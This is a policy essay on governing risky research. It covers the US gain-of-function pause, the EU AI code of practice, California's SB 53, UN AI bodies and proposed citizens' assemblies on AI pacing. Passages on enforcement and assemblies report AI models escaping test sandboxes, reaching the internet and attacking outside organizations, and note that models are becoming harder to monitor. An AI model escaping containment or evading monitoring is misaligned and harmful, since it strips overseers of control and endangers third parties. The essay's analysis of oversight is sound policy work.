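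The advisory board reached similar conclusions in January 2023. Its draft report made 13 recommendations, including a broader definition and an end to some of the exemptions for surveillance and vaccine work (Congressional Research Service, 2023). The board warned that emphasizing pathogens that were both highly transmissible and highly virulent "could result in overlooking some research" (Washington Examiner, *Advisers call for greater NIH oversight of pathogens including coronavirus*). HHS had taken those two conditions almost word for word from the board's 2016 advice, so the board was criticizing its own earlier work. By then, the COVID-19 pandemic had shown that a virus can do great damage even if it kills only a small percentage of the people it infects.

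One disputed project shows how much depended on the wording of the rules. NIH had funded a study of bat coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, and reportedly concluded that neither the pause nor the framework applied to it. Critics think both should have applied. Others agree with NIH, arguing that the researchers had not made the original virus more transmissible because it could already infect human cells. Resolving this dispute would not settle how the COVID-19 pandemic began. But if specialists can disagree about whether a completed experiment met the definition, officials will find it even harder to predict which proposed experiments will.

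*High Risk Research* (GAO, 2026) reports that, as of December 2025, HHS had still not adopted GAO's recommendations on defining the terms and explaining the review.

### Did the pause do more good than harm?

Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist then at Harvard, called the pause "really excellent news" when it began (Scientific American's *U.S. Suspends Risky Disease Research*). He later described the framework as "a small step forward" because it created a formal process for evaluating the experiments. He still thought a proper review should reject them, because they had done almost nothing to prepare the world for a pandemic. On that view, stopping even 11 projects reduced a real danger with little loss, and the exemptions protected the most urgent work.

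At the advisory board's final meeting, its chair, Samuel Stanley, said the pause had also created uncertainty among researchers it did not cover and might have discouraged young scientists from entering the field. Stanley supported the research, so he was not neutral, but he was well placed to hear such complaints. Ryan Ritterson of Gryphon told the same meeting that many researchers had stopped work without knowing whether they needed to. The Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier had bird flu proposals approved before the pause and then put on hold. In December 2017 he was hoping to resubmit them.

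The harm from the delay depends on what the experiments would have achieved, and experts disagree about that. GAO interviewed eight specialists for its 2026 report. Seven said that the research had advanced scientific knowledge, and seven said that it could pose safety or security risks. They split evenly on whether it had helped produce vaccines and treatments. This is weak evidence for either side, because GAO did not choose the eight to represent the field and most of the journal articles it reviewed were commentaries.

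The length of the pause is harder to defend than the pause itself. It gave the board time to commission a new study. But Casagrande presented that study in January 2016, and the government kept the pause for another 23 months, even though Stanley had urged officials to replace it as quickly as possible. A clearer definition of the paused research, and someone to answer scientists' questions, would have prevented some of the unnecessary stoppages without allowing any of the experiments that caused concern.

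### New rules in 2024, 2025 and 2026

In May 2024 the White House published a policy that addressed several of the criticisms. It combined two sets of rules and extended the definition to pathogens likely to cause moderate disease. Institutions had a year to prepare before it took effect on May 6, 2025. On May 5 President Trump signed an executive order directing the White House science office to revise or replace the policy within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The order also called for suspending federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in the meantime, and NIH put the suspension into effect that June.

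The 120 days ended on September 2, 2025, without a new policy (Reason, 2025). The government released the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (U.S. Government, 2026) on July 28, 2026, almost 11 months late. The advisory board had declined to list forbidden studies, but this policy bans federal funding for research that has a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes, if serious harm to society could follow. One of these outcomes is making a biological agent more transmissible. The ban also covers the creation of mirror organisms, the hazard that biologists discussed at Asilomar in 2025.

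A single new federal body must review research that might produce one of these outcomes but does not meet the definition of dangerous work. Reviewers should normally finish within 90 days and, like the 2017 group, make a recommendation to the agency. The penalties are much heavier than in 2017. Researchers and institutions that break the rules can lose their federal funding and become ineligible for new life-science money for up to five years.

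A footnote to the ban's definition says that the possible benefits for vaccines and treatments should be weighed against the possible harm, so an official who takes it seriously could approve work that another would consider forbidden. Lipsitch, now at Stanford, has long wanted stricter rules, but said this policy could prove too lax or too strict in practice. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins, thinks the policy is meant to frighten scientists away from infectious disease research altogether. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规引发科学界争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the policy, includes both scientists' comments.

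According to the same report, 40 projects suspended in 2025 remained on hold in September 2026, about half of them on tuberculosis. Some scientists objected that tuberculosis is an odd priority for rules against pandemics because it spreads slowly and doctors can treat it. The suspension continues until the review body exists and agencies have issued guidance. The policy set a deadline of October 18 for the body. It gives two deadlines for the guidance in different places, November 17, 2026, and January 16, 2027.

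The ban does not cover purely computational research unless it involves a country, institution or person on the government's list of concerns. Scientists can therefore use software, including AI, to design new biological agents, but the policy applies once someone proposes to make one. The White House science office is to convene a group to monitor the field.

Privately funded work is a larger gap. Gryphon estimated in 2023 that about a quarter of American research on human pathogens takes place in the private sector. Institutions that take federal life-science money must now report their privately funded work of this kind, but a company with no federal money is only encouraged to adopt similar precautions. The advisory board recommended in 2016 that oversight apply regardless of who pays. Ten years later, according to the policy's first footnote, stopping all such research would still require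 a new law.

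## Expert drafting of AI rules in Brussels and Sacramento, 2024–2026

The European Union and California wrote rules for frontier AI while development continued, unlike the American officials who paused virus research. In the EU, thirteen experts produced a code of practice in a little over nine months. California enacted an AI bill a year after vetoing another. Both the EU code and the California law predate the slowdown commitments that AI companies made in late 2026.

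### Thirteen authors and a thousand participants

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires all companies that provide general-purpose AI models (those that can perform many different tasks) to document their models and have a copyright policy. Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as help with cyberattacks or loss of human control. Legislators left most of the details of how to do this to a code of practice, due by early May 2025.

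The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, picked five chairs and eight vice-chairs from independent experts who had applied. They ran four working groups, on transparency and copyright, risk assessment, technical safeguards, and company governance. Nearly 1,000 participants joined the opening meeting online on September 30, 2024, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The participants included AI companies, businesses that build on their models, copyright holders, academics and campaign groups.

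The participants could comment but not vote. In each round the chairs published a draft, the working groups discussed it, participants had two weeks to send written comments, and the chairs decided what to change. Anyone who objected to a sentence had to persuade the chairs, whereas at the UN biodiversity convention a single government can block one. Drafts appeared in November and December 2024 and March 2025, and the final text appeared on July 10, 2025, about ten weeks late.

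Oliver, Peukert and colleagues (2024) admitted in the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that they had not had time to work out detailed proposals. They planned to add performance indicators, which would give companies a specific way to show that they had kept each commitment. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) contained 2 commitments for all providers and 16 more for those with the most advanced models, but no indicators. The chairs had strengthened the reporting duties instead, so officials would have to judge compliance largely from companies' own reports.

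AI companies also had their own workshops with the chairs in every round. In April 2025 two groups that monitor lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained that this gave the companies privileged access while other participants had little chance to speak. The European Commission had justified the workshops by saying that the code applied mainly to model providers and that the AI Office was making the discussions transparent. Drafters need to ask companies what a measure would cost, but critics were not in the workshops to challenge the answers. In South Korea's reactor debate, by contrast, each camp could rebut the other in front of the panel.

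### How a voluntary code acquires force

The code is voluntary and creates no new legal duties, according to Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*. But companies that sign it can show that they comply with the AI Act by following it, and the Commission and a board of member states have endorsed it as adequate for this purpose, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

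Signing the code is the easier option for most companies. A company that refuses has the same duties under the Act but must prove in some other way that it meets them. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists the likely alternatives, including independent evaluations and extensive documentation. The company may also face closer scrutiny from regulators, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU Releases Final Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025).

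The Commission lists 21 companies as signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta declined, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list either.

The duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand documents, get access to models, order companies to reduce risks, and impose fines. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

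### Outside testing, from first draft to last

According to *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better* (Soder and Oueslati, 2025), the most contentious measure was a requirement that outsiders assess advanced models before release. The requirement changed with each version.

| Version | What the provider of an advanced model would have to do |
|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Ensure "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment" |
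| Second draft, December 2024 | Also give evaluators enough time, engineering help and computing power, with few restrictions on access |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Obtain an outside assessment, with exemptions based on the company's own expertise or on the model's similarity to one already judged safe |
| Final code, July 2025 | Have outsiders evaluate the model unless it is at least as safe as an earlier one, or an early search finds no qualified evaluator |

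The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large-scale models in first draft* singled out external testing as a new feature. Industry groups opposed it. Euronews (2025) quoted a lobbyist for the technology association CCIA who called the external assessments burdensome, and another from DOT Europe who said the Act did not require them. The industry blog Project DisCo added that legislators had explicitly rejected mandatory external assessment when they negotiated the Act. Companies also argued that qualified evaluators were scarce and their methods immature.

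Soder and Oueslati replied that model testers have a lot of freedom in choosing their methods, so a company that tests its own model can bias the result. EU law already requires outside assessment of syringes and boilers. A small business building on a large company's model also has little power to demand proof that the model is safe. Soder and Oueslati proposed exempting a company from outside assessment only if it could not find a qualified assessor in a four-week search, which would deal with the shortage of assessors and give new evaluators a reason to enter the market.

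The human rights group WITNESS (2025) also criticized the third draft, saying that its exemptions gave companies too much room to avoid outside scrutiny. The final code dropped the exemption for companies with enough expertise of their own. It gives a public call lasting 20 working days, or four weeks, as an example of an adequate search. The result is close to what Soder and Oueslati had asked for, though the chairs may have come up with that figure independently.

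The companies also won concessions. The final code kept the exemption for models similar to safe ones, although it applies only if the new model is no more capable than the earlier one on relevant tests, so it should not cover a model that advances the frontier. The code also requires outside evaluation only of the model, whereas Soder and Oueslati wanted outsiders to review how the company manages risk as well.

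The industry's best objection was legal. The Act's preamble allows internal or external testing, as appropriate, so the chairs were asking for more than the legislators had. One reply is that a voluntary code may ask for more because nobody has to sign it, but this reply weakens as regulators put more pressure on companies that refuse.

### The first months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By then it faced a difficult case, since OpenAI had disclosed in July that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic reported that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organizations.

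Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but officials found them insufficient and sent formal requests, Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said in October that the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. Officials' first questions therefore included the measure that companies had fought hardest. In November the Commission wanted more details, including about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

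*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on December 6 that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the companies' replies.

The Act may not cover the two incidents, because it exempts research and both took place during testing. The Commission could argue that the companies failed to assess risks adequately during internal research, but lawyers doubt that the law covers this. During the drafting, Project DisCo had objected to requirements for the development phase because many models never reach the market. That argument looks weaker now that models still in testing have harmed outside organizations. Whether the rules cover development also matters for any slowdown, because a rule that applies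 only at release cannot limit what a company trains or uses internally.

Enforcement also depends on staff. The AI Office's safety unit has only about 40 people, according to a New York Times count cited in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, complained that enforcement was not at the level he wanted. In an open letter, several civil society groups and researchers pointed out that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations. The European Commission prefers to begin with technical discussions, which it had been holding with companies since 2025. These discussions can improve a company's practices, but outsiders cannot tell whether they did.

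### From a veto to a law in California

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024, the day before the Brussels process opened. The bill, by state senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans before training, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors every year. Newsom objected that the bill selected models by size and cost, not by whether people used them in risky settings, and that smaller models could be just as dangerous.

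Newsom asked three experts for advice: Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment; and Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford. Li had publicly opposed SB 1047, so supporters of the bill had reason to expect a report favoring the companies. The group published a draft on March 18, 2025, and invited comments through a form with five questions, according to the AI Alliance's *Feedback on the Draft Report by Joint California Policy Working Group*. The final report followed on June 17.

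*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) argued that the state should first make sure that information about AI risks becomes available, through public disclosure, protection for employees who report dangers, and outside evaluation. It based this on the history of other industries, including tobacco, where companies had concealed evidence of harm. The report did not endorse any bill. The Transparency Coalition's *Complete guide to the California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) welcomed it as a step forward, so even with Li involved, the report could appeal to readers outside the industry.

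Wiener already had a smaller bill, SB 53, before the legislature. In July 2025 he added the report's main ideas on transparency to it, and Newsom signed the bill on September 29, exactly a year after the veto.

| Recommendation | What SB 53 did with it |
|---|---|
| Public information about safety practices | Large developers must publish a safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model |
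| Reporting of dangerous incidents | Developers must tell the state's emergency office within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Covers employees whose work concerns serious safety risks, but not contractors |
| Outside evaluation, with legal protection for independent researchers | Large developers must disclose how far they used outside evaluators, but need not use any; researchers got no new protection |
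| Thresholds that do not rely on computing power alone | The main duties depend on both training compute and annual revenue above $500 million |

An earlier version of SB 53 included yearly outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed them before the final vote. Outside scrutiny was therefore the contested issue in Sacramento too, and it ended up much weaker there than in Brussels. SB 53 also set up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster. That idea came from SB 1047, an earlier bill, rather than from the experts.

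In August 2025 OpenAI urged Newsom to treat companies that had signed the EU code as complying with California's requirements. SB 53 did not go that far. It allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for the smallest companies it counts as large developers, compared with a maximum of 3 percent under the EU rules.

### Why both were quick

The Brussels drafters finished 283 days after the opening meeting, which easily passes the third test. California only just passes if the count starts on the day of the veto, when Newsom announced that he would work with the three experts. The Transparency Coalition says the group began a little later, at the end of 2024.

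Deadlines helped in both places. The AI Act set a due date for the code and allowed the Commission to write common rules itself if no adequate code existed by August 2, 2025. Anyone who dragged out the talks risked having less influence over the text. California's experts had no such fallback, but the legislature's session ended in mid-September, and a bill not passed by then would have had to wait until the following year.

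In both places, a few people did the writing. Rishi Bommasani, one of the two lead writers of California's report, and Anka Reuel, a contributor to it, were also vice-chairs in Brussels. Authors who already know the subject and one another can work fast, though they are likely to overlook the same things.

Politicians had also done preparatory work. The Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than three years before it took effect. If the time spent on such preparation counted, both the code and Cambridge's DNA ordinance would fail the third test. In Sacramento, Wiener could add the experts' ideas to a bill that was already before the legislature. The governor had asked for the experts' advice himself, which made a second veto awkward.

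SB 53 passes the first test because it is a law. The code passes only in part, since a company may reject it and comply with the Act in another way. Both processes drew on technical expertise. The code's drafters included leading AI researchers but depended on companies for much of what they knew about unreleased models. SB 53 consists mainly of disclosure rules, which require less technical knowledge to write.

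The drafters saved a great deal of time by letting companies decide how much risk is acceptable, which is a question of values. Under the code, each company sets its own criteria for accepting a systemic risk, and under SB 53, it publishes the thresholds it has chosen. A regulator can punish a company for breaking its own limit, but will find it much harder to object that the limit was too high.

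### A UN panel to advise and a Dialogue to talk

Yoshua Bengio, who had chaired the code's working group on technical safeguards, now leads the much larger Independent International Scientific Panel on AI with the journalist Maria Ressa. The UN General Assembly created the panel in August 2025 to assess the evidence, along with the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments, companies and civic groups discuss policy.

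The panel has 40 members, chosen from more than 2,600 candidates, according to the United Nations (2026). They serve in a personal capacity, not as government representatives. Their preliminary report came out in time for the first Dialogue, held in Geneva on July 6 and 7, 2026. The report covered seven areas, including the state of the science, security, human rights and the economy, and in it the panel warned that safeguards were not keeping up with AI's capabilities, as IISD reported. At the report's launch, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told governments "do not wait", according to UN News (2026).

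The panel was informed and fairly quick, publishing its first report less than a year after the General Assembly's resolution. But its mandate is to produce reports that are relevant to policy but don't prescribe it. The co-chairs described the first report as a common baseline of evidence for governments everywhere, according to Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded. Such a baseline is probably most useful to countries with few AI specialists, which would otherwise have to rely on what the companies tell them.

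The Dialogue has no power to decide anything either. Its purpose, as quoted in Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*, is to "discuss international cooperation, share best practices and lessons learned". The two-day meeting covered four themes and drew on more than 1,500 written submissions. The next session is in New York in May 2027, and campaigners hope to add a citizens' track. Even a unanimous Dialogue could not oblige a company to do anything, because the General Assembly that created it can only make recommendations to states. Brussels and Sacramento could turn expert advice into legal duties because each had a legislature, which the UN lacks.

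A binding international rule would need a treaty or matching national laws. According to Uuk, Finland and Norway have led a call, signed by 20 other countries and supported by the EU, for an international organization to monitor AI safety. The American government opposes international regulation of AI, and the companies with the most advanced models are mostly American.

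## Public deliberation on AI and the proposed assembly on its pace

Experts, politicians and organized groups wrote the European Union's and California's AI rules. Ordinary people have mostly given their views on AI in exercises run by AI companies. In August 2026 Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, proposed asking people around the world what AI should be for. In September she and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, proposed a citizens' assembly on how fast frontier AI should advance.

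### What the companies asked the public

Landemore describes the main company exercises in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*. She knows one of them first-hand because she advised OpenAI on its program.

| Company and year | Who took part | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2022 | Nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries | Discussed harassment in virtual reality in small online groups |
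| Anthropic, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans | Supplied principles for an AI model to follow |
| OpenAI, 2023 | 10 teams, out of nearly 1,000 applicants | Built prototypes for gathering public views on AI |
| Meta, 2023 and 2024 | More than 1,000 people each time, from several countries | Discussed how open chatbots should be with users, how to handle cultural differences, and how long to keep data |
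| Anthropic, 2025 | Nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries | Told an AI interviewer how they used AI and what they hoped to use it for |

None of these exercises obliged a company to do anything. Anthropic's 2023 experiment came closest to changing a product. The company trains its Claude models on a "constitution", a set of principles for how they should behave. With the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, it trained a test model on the public's principles, and in some areas that model's answers were less biased than those of a model trained on Anthropic's own principles. Anthropic later added one of the public's principles, on respect for disability rights, to Claude's constitution. But a small internal team wrote the new constitution it published in January 2026, with input from Claude and a few outside experts.

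OpenAI's grants paid for experiments in method. One team's report, *Recursive Public* (Devine, Krasodomski-Jones and colleagues, 2023), examined who should make decisions about AI and under what oversight. OpenAI also worked with the Collective Intelligence Project on a survey of about a thousand Americans. In a conversation published by Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, Tang summed up the early results by saying that people wanted OpenAI to be more accountable to its users. Landemore thinks the grants never amounted to anything close to what OpenAI's reach could support.

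Meta's forums were the most deliberative of the company exercises, because participants argued with one another instead of only answering a questionnaire. They do not seem to have changed who writes Meta's rules. In September 2025, after press reports about Meta's internal chatbot guidelines, Siu (2025) complained in *Let the Public Govern AI* that a small group still decided such rules behind closed doors. Alice Siu is associate director of the Stanford laboratory that helped run Meta's first forum, so she had good reason to mention the forum's influence if she had seen any.

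### A text message to 200,000 people

Governments have run fewer exercises, but one in Taiwan led quickly to new laws. In March 2024 the government wanted to stop scam ads that used deepfakes, AI-generated imitations of real people, without censoring the internet. Tang, then the digital minister, has described the process in talks transcribed on SayIt, a public archive. Officials texted 200,000 random numbers to ask what to do, and chose 447 people who together resembled the population.

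Participants met online in 44 groups of about ten. AI software showed them transcripts, summarized the discussion, prompted quiet members to speak and limited interruptions to five seconds. It did not judge the proposals. A group could put forward an idea only if every member could live with the result. Tang explains on SayIt that this rule kept the most drastic ideas from going further. Most participants wanted advertisers to prove their identity and sign their advertisements digitally. They also wanted platforms to pay for losses caused by unsigned advertisements, and the government to slow the connections of any foreign platform that refused. The legislature passed a digital signature law in May and an anti-fraud law in July, according to SayIt (2025).

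If the two laws count as the decision, Taiwan went from deliberation to binding rules in about four months and easily passes the first and third tests. It probably passes the second too, since judging whether platforms should verify their advertisers takes little knowledge of how AI works. However, this account comes from the minister responsible, and legislators might have acted without the panel. The subject was also unusually favorable, because hardly anyone defends fraudulent advertisements and Taiwan could pressure foreign platforms by itself, whereas it could not slow down a laboratory in California.

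Belgium convened a citizens' panel on AI in Brussels in February 2024, while it held the presidency of the Council of the EU. The panel could only advise, and negotiators had agreed on the AI Act two months earlier. In California, a state office runs Engaged California, an AI-assisted platform on which residents have been discussing AI's effects on work and society. The platform can inform the state's politicians but cannot make rules. Gardels, in *AI Needs Public Feedback At Scale Before It's Too Late*, notes that one of its main designers was Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who also co-led the state's expert report on frontier AI and has since become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer.

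### Landemore's three tiers

Landemore would prefer in-person deliberation in as many countries as possible, ending in a global citizens' assembly. She had argued for something similar with Andrew Sorota and Tang in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (2023). Her preferred process would take years, and she doubts there is enough time, so her August plan begins with the fastest method and adds slower ones if time allows.

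1. **A consultation run by AI models.** Chatbots would ask people what they want from AI, what it should never be allowed to do and who should govern it. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI each reach roughly a billion people a month. Landemore expects an interim draft within months, with results broken down by region so that real disagreements stay visible.
2. **Online deliberation.** People would discuss the draft with each other in real time, with AI facilitators, and correct or replace parts of it. She says this would take longer to organize but would still be fast enough. She gives no figure.
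3. **Assemblies in person and online.** Local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible, would feed into a global assembly that could ratify, amend or replace the earlier text. This is the part that takes several years.

The order is sensible because the plan produces a draft even if time runs out, but that draft would be weak. In the first tier each person talks to a chatbot, so nobody has to answer another person's objection. Only users of American chatbots would take part, which leaves out most people in China, who mainly use domestic ones. Landemore concedes that the draft would have limited legitimacy. She replies that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and that later generations corrected this instead of starting again. But those corrections took a century or more in many countries.

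The final text would not be legally binding either. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court enforces but which governments and campaigners have invoked for decades. She adds that countries or companies that refuse to take part could lose access to joint safety research, computing power or chips. A declaration can't impose those penalties. The governments and companies that control the chips would have to agree to impose them, and in doing so they would make the binding decision themselves.

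A rival American proposal would give the public a smaller role. Tech Policy Press' *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* describes a council of 100 people from across the country who would serve for two years after a three-month briefing. They would select three AI constitutions from a pool of finished drafts, some of them from the frontier labs. Members would avoid the drafting that took up so much of the French climate convention, but whoever supplies the drafts would have a great deal of influence.

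### Why two racers might both prefer to slow down

Landemore and Tang's September essay, *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), turns from what AI should be for to how fast it should advance. It starts from the fact that Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk had all just agreed that frontier AI needed pacing, yet the race continued. It describes American labs racing each other within a larger race between the United States and China. The fear that China will win is the labs' and officials' main argument against binding rules at home.

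Landemore and Tang think such a race is closer to a stag hunt than to a prisoner's dilemma, which is how many people describe it. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. In the stag hunt, a parable from Rousseau, hunters can bring down a stag only if all of them keep to their posts. Any one of them can leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal, and then the stag escapes. Every hunter prefers the stag and settles for the hare only after losing confidence in the others.

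Some invented numbers show how much depends on the difference. They give the value to one country of each outcome.

| | The other country paces | The other country races |
|---|---|---|
| **This country paces** | 4 | 0 |
| **This country races** | 3 | 2 |

Let *p* be the probability that the other country will pace. Pacing is then worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so pacing is better if *p* is above two-thirds. A country that puts the chance at 50 percent will race, even though it would prefer that both countries slow down. It could change its mind if it had good enough evidence that its rival would pace.

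If racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3, racing is better whatever the other side does, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Even proof that the other side was pacing would not make pacing the better choice. So the argument depends on how much a government thinks a lead is worth. Landemore and Tang say that a temporary lead might ruin everyone, including the leader. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, likewise hold that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both states. President Trump seems to value the lead much more highly. He told reporters in September that "whoever wins AI, wins", as Hendrix (2026) reports in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*. A government that believes this would have to be persuaded of the danger before assurance about China could change its choice.

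### Could an assembly supply the assurance?

Landemore and Tang say assurance requires both verification and a witness every side believes. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outside evaluators access much like an employee's, which would provide some of the verification. But a rival has little reason to trust evaluators whom the labs engage and who apply the labs' own thresholds. To address this, Landemore and Tang propose a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both labs and governments.

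Independence would make the assembly's reports more honest, but their value would still depend on the observer's chance of noticing a breach. Suppose a government thinks its rival is equally likely to be keeping to the agreed pace and to be racing in secret, and an observer who never raises a false alarm reports no breach. That report should reassure the government only to the extent that the observer would have noticed secret racing.

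- If the observer would catch a secret race one time in five, the government should raise its estimate that the rival is pacing from 50 to about 56 percent.
- If the observer would catch it half the time, the estimate rises to 67 percent, the point at which pacing starts to pay in the table above.
- If the observer would catch it nine times in ten, the estimate rises to 91 percent.

An assembly with no right to enter data centers or read a company's records would detect almost no cheating by itself. Its report would be equally reassuring whether or not the rival country was cheating, so a careful government would ignore it. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) offers a better approach by calling for shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, which would not require the two countries to trust each other.

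An assembly could still be useful alongside inspectors. It could set the thresholds, which the labs now define for themselves. It could also appoint the evaluators and hear their findings in public, which would answer the complaint that the labs choose their own judges. But the evaluators would first need access to the labs, and only two American companies have pledged it so far. That access would not help Washington learn what a laboratory in China is doing. The American and Chinese governments might also distrust a panel that included each other's citizens, who might face pressure at home.

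The prospects are better for the race among American labs, which operate under one legal system. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are building a body called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, modeled on the self-regulator of American stockbrokers, to coordinate pre-release testing and incident reporting. Austin objects that stockbrokers' self-regulation works only because a federal agency supervises it, and the new authority has no such supervisor. An assembly could make the labs' body more representative and more open, but the assembly would lack a federal agency's power to investigate and punish.

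Its members would also have to consider whether different kinds of AI should move at different speeds. Two days before the essay appeared, Tang told a Japanese broadcaster that some kinds, such as translation, should keep accelerating, and that computing power meant for the least understood systems should go to areas known to be safe (SayIt's *2026-09-21 BS-TBS Hōdō 1930 Interview Summary*). To apply that, someone would have to decide which systems belong in which group, and the Brussels experts took nine months to write rules of that kind.

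Opponents might also think the assembly's answer is settled in advance. In the five American polls that Hendrix compared, 55 to 77 percent of adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. A worldwide panel would be less predictable. Landemore expects people in Africa and India to put more weight on development and less on precaution than people in the West.

### Which tasks suit an assembly

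In Britain, the campaign Pull the Plug wants the government to fund binding citizens' assemblies on AI and carry out their decisions. An assembly cannot bind Parliament, so the government could only promise to adopt its decisions, unless Parliament first passed a law giving the assembly some power. As with Macron's promise in France, ministers could make regulations on their own but could not pass new laws.

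Some critics think binding assemblies would probably be a disaster, because large parts of the public have been badly wrong about vaccines, genetically modified crops and nuclear power. Supporters reply that assembly members, unlike people answering a poll, get paid time to study one subject and question experts about it. South Korea offers some evidence for this. Support for finishing the two nuclear reactors rose as the panel learned more, which should encourage critics who think the public is too afraid of nuclear power. The result is less reassuring about AI, because companies hold much of the evidence and nobody could have put it in a briefing book.

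Another objection is that assemblies are temporary. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* criticizes the emphasis on lotteries and deliberation in research on AI and democracy, including Landemore's. It argues for studying the lasting publics that shape collective behavior and how AI might change them. This matters for a slowdown lasting years, because a panel that dissolved after its report could not notice if the labs stopped following its recommendations.

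*What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* gives the most useful reply to both enthusiasts and critics because it separates four tasks. Assemblies are well suited to stating values, including how much risk a society will bear and for what. They are badly suited to diagnosing a technical incident, because the work is urgent, requires specialists and may involve information that is dangerous to share. They also should not choose the response during an emergency, but they can set limits beforehand on what officials may do. Afterwards, they can review whether institutions acted legitimately.

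During OpenAI's pause in September, for example, engineers had to find out how the agent got out of its sandbox, and lay assembly members would have slowed them down. But an assembly could have decided in advance how long officials may halt a company's training without a hearing, and what they must publish about their reasons. It could also have examined later whether OpenAI resumed too early, which the company currently judges for itself.

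The four tasks are harder to keep apart than this suggests. The post's example of an assembly working on values is the French climate convention, whose members spent much of their time on detailed measures and never learned whether these would meet the target. Germany's ethics commission based much of its case on a largely technical comparison of energy risks. An assembly that sets an acceptable level of risk needs a rough idea of that risk, and a reviewing assembly needs the records. Cambridge's residents managed their task because they were judging rules that specialists had already written. That is probably the best model for an AI assembly if there are already rules for it to judge.

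### Machines that run the meeting

AI tools could speed up some of this. They can sort thousands of comments into themes, translate, explain technical documents in plain language and keep a discussion moving. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, describes how Fort Collins, Colorado, used AI to analyze more than 4,000 long responses about a disputed piece of land, which a city of that size could not have read so closely before.

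In the best-known experiment, published in *Science* in 2024, Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, tested AI as a mediator. Their system reads each member's written opinion, drafts a statement for the group and revises it after members criticize the draft. People in Britain preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time, and groups tended to move closer together. This is promising, but preferring a statement doesn't mean a group has made a better decision, and the participants exchanged views only through the system. Bakker later suggested the idea of a global AI constitution, which Landemore took up.

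Weinberg worries most about what summaries leave out. If 200 people out of 10,000 raise a concern about one immigrant neighborhood, a summarizer may drop it or fold it into a general heading such as "community impact". Existing tools also tend to exaggerate agreement and favor the language most participants use. Participants and organizers can't easily notice these problems because nobody has time to read all the original comments. Weinberg wants participants to be able to see how the software classified their comments and object. Weinberg also wants independent tests of whether a tool preserves dissent as well as human summarizers do, and says tools that fail should not be used for public deliberation.

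The models also have their own leanings. Landemore cites an investigation by *The Economist* that compared 25 frontier models with the World Values Survey, which covers 88 countries. The models' apparent values were often more extreme than the average respondent's, and in some cases more secular or individualist than those of any society. She suggests having several models argue with each other, so that outsiders can check a record of their disagreements. This should help with the faults of any one model, but less with faults they all share, and a few companies would still control all of them.

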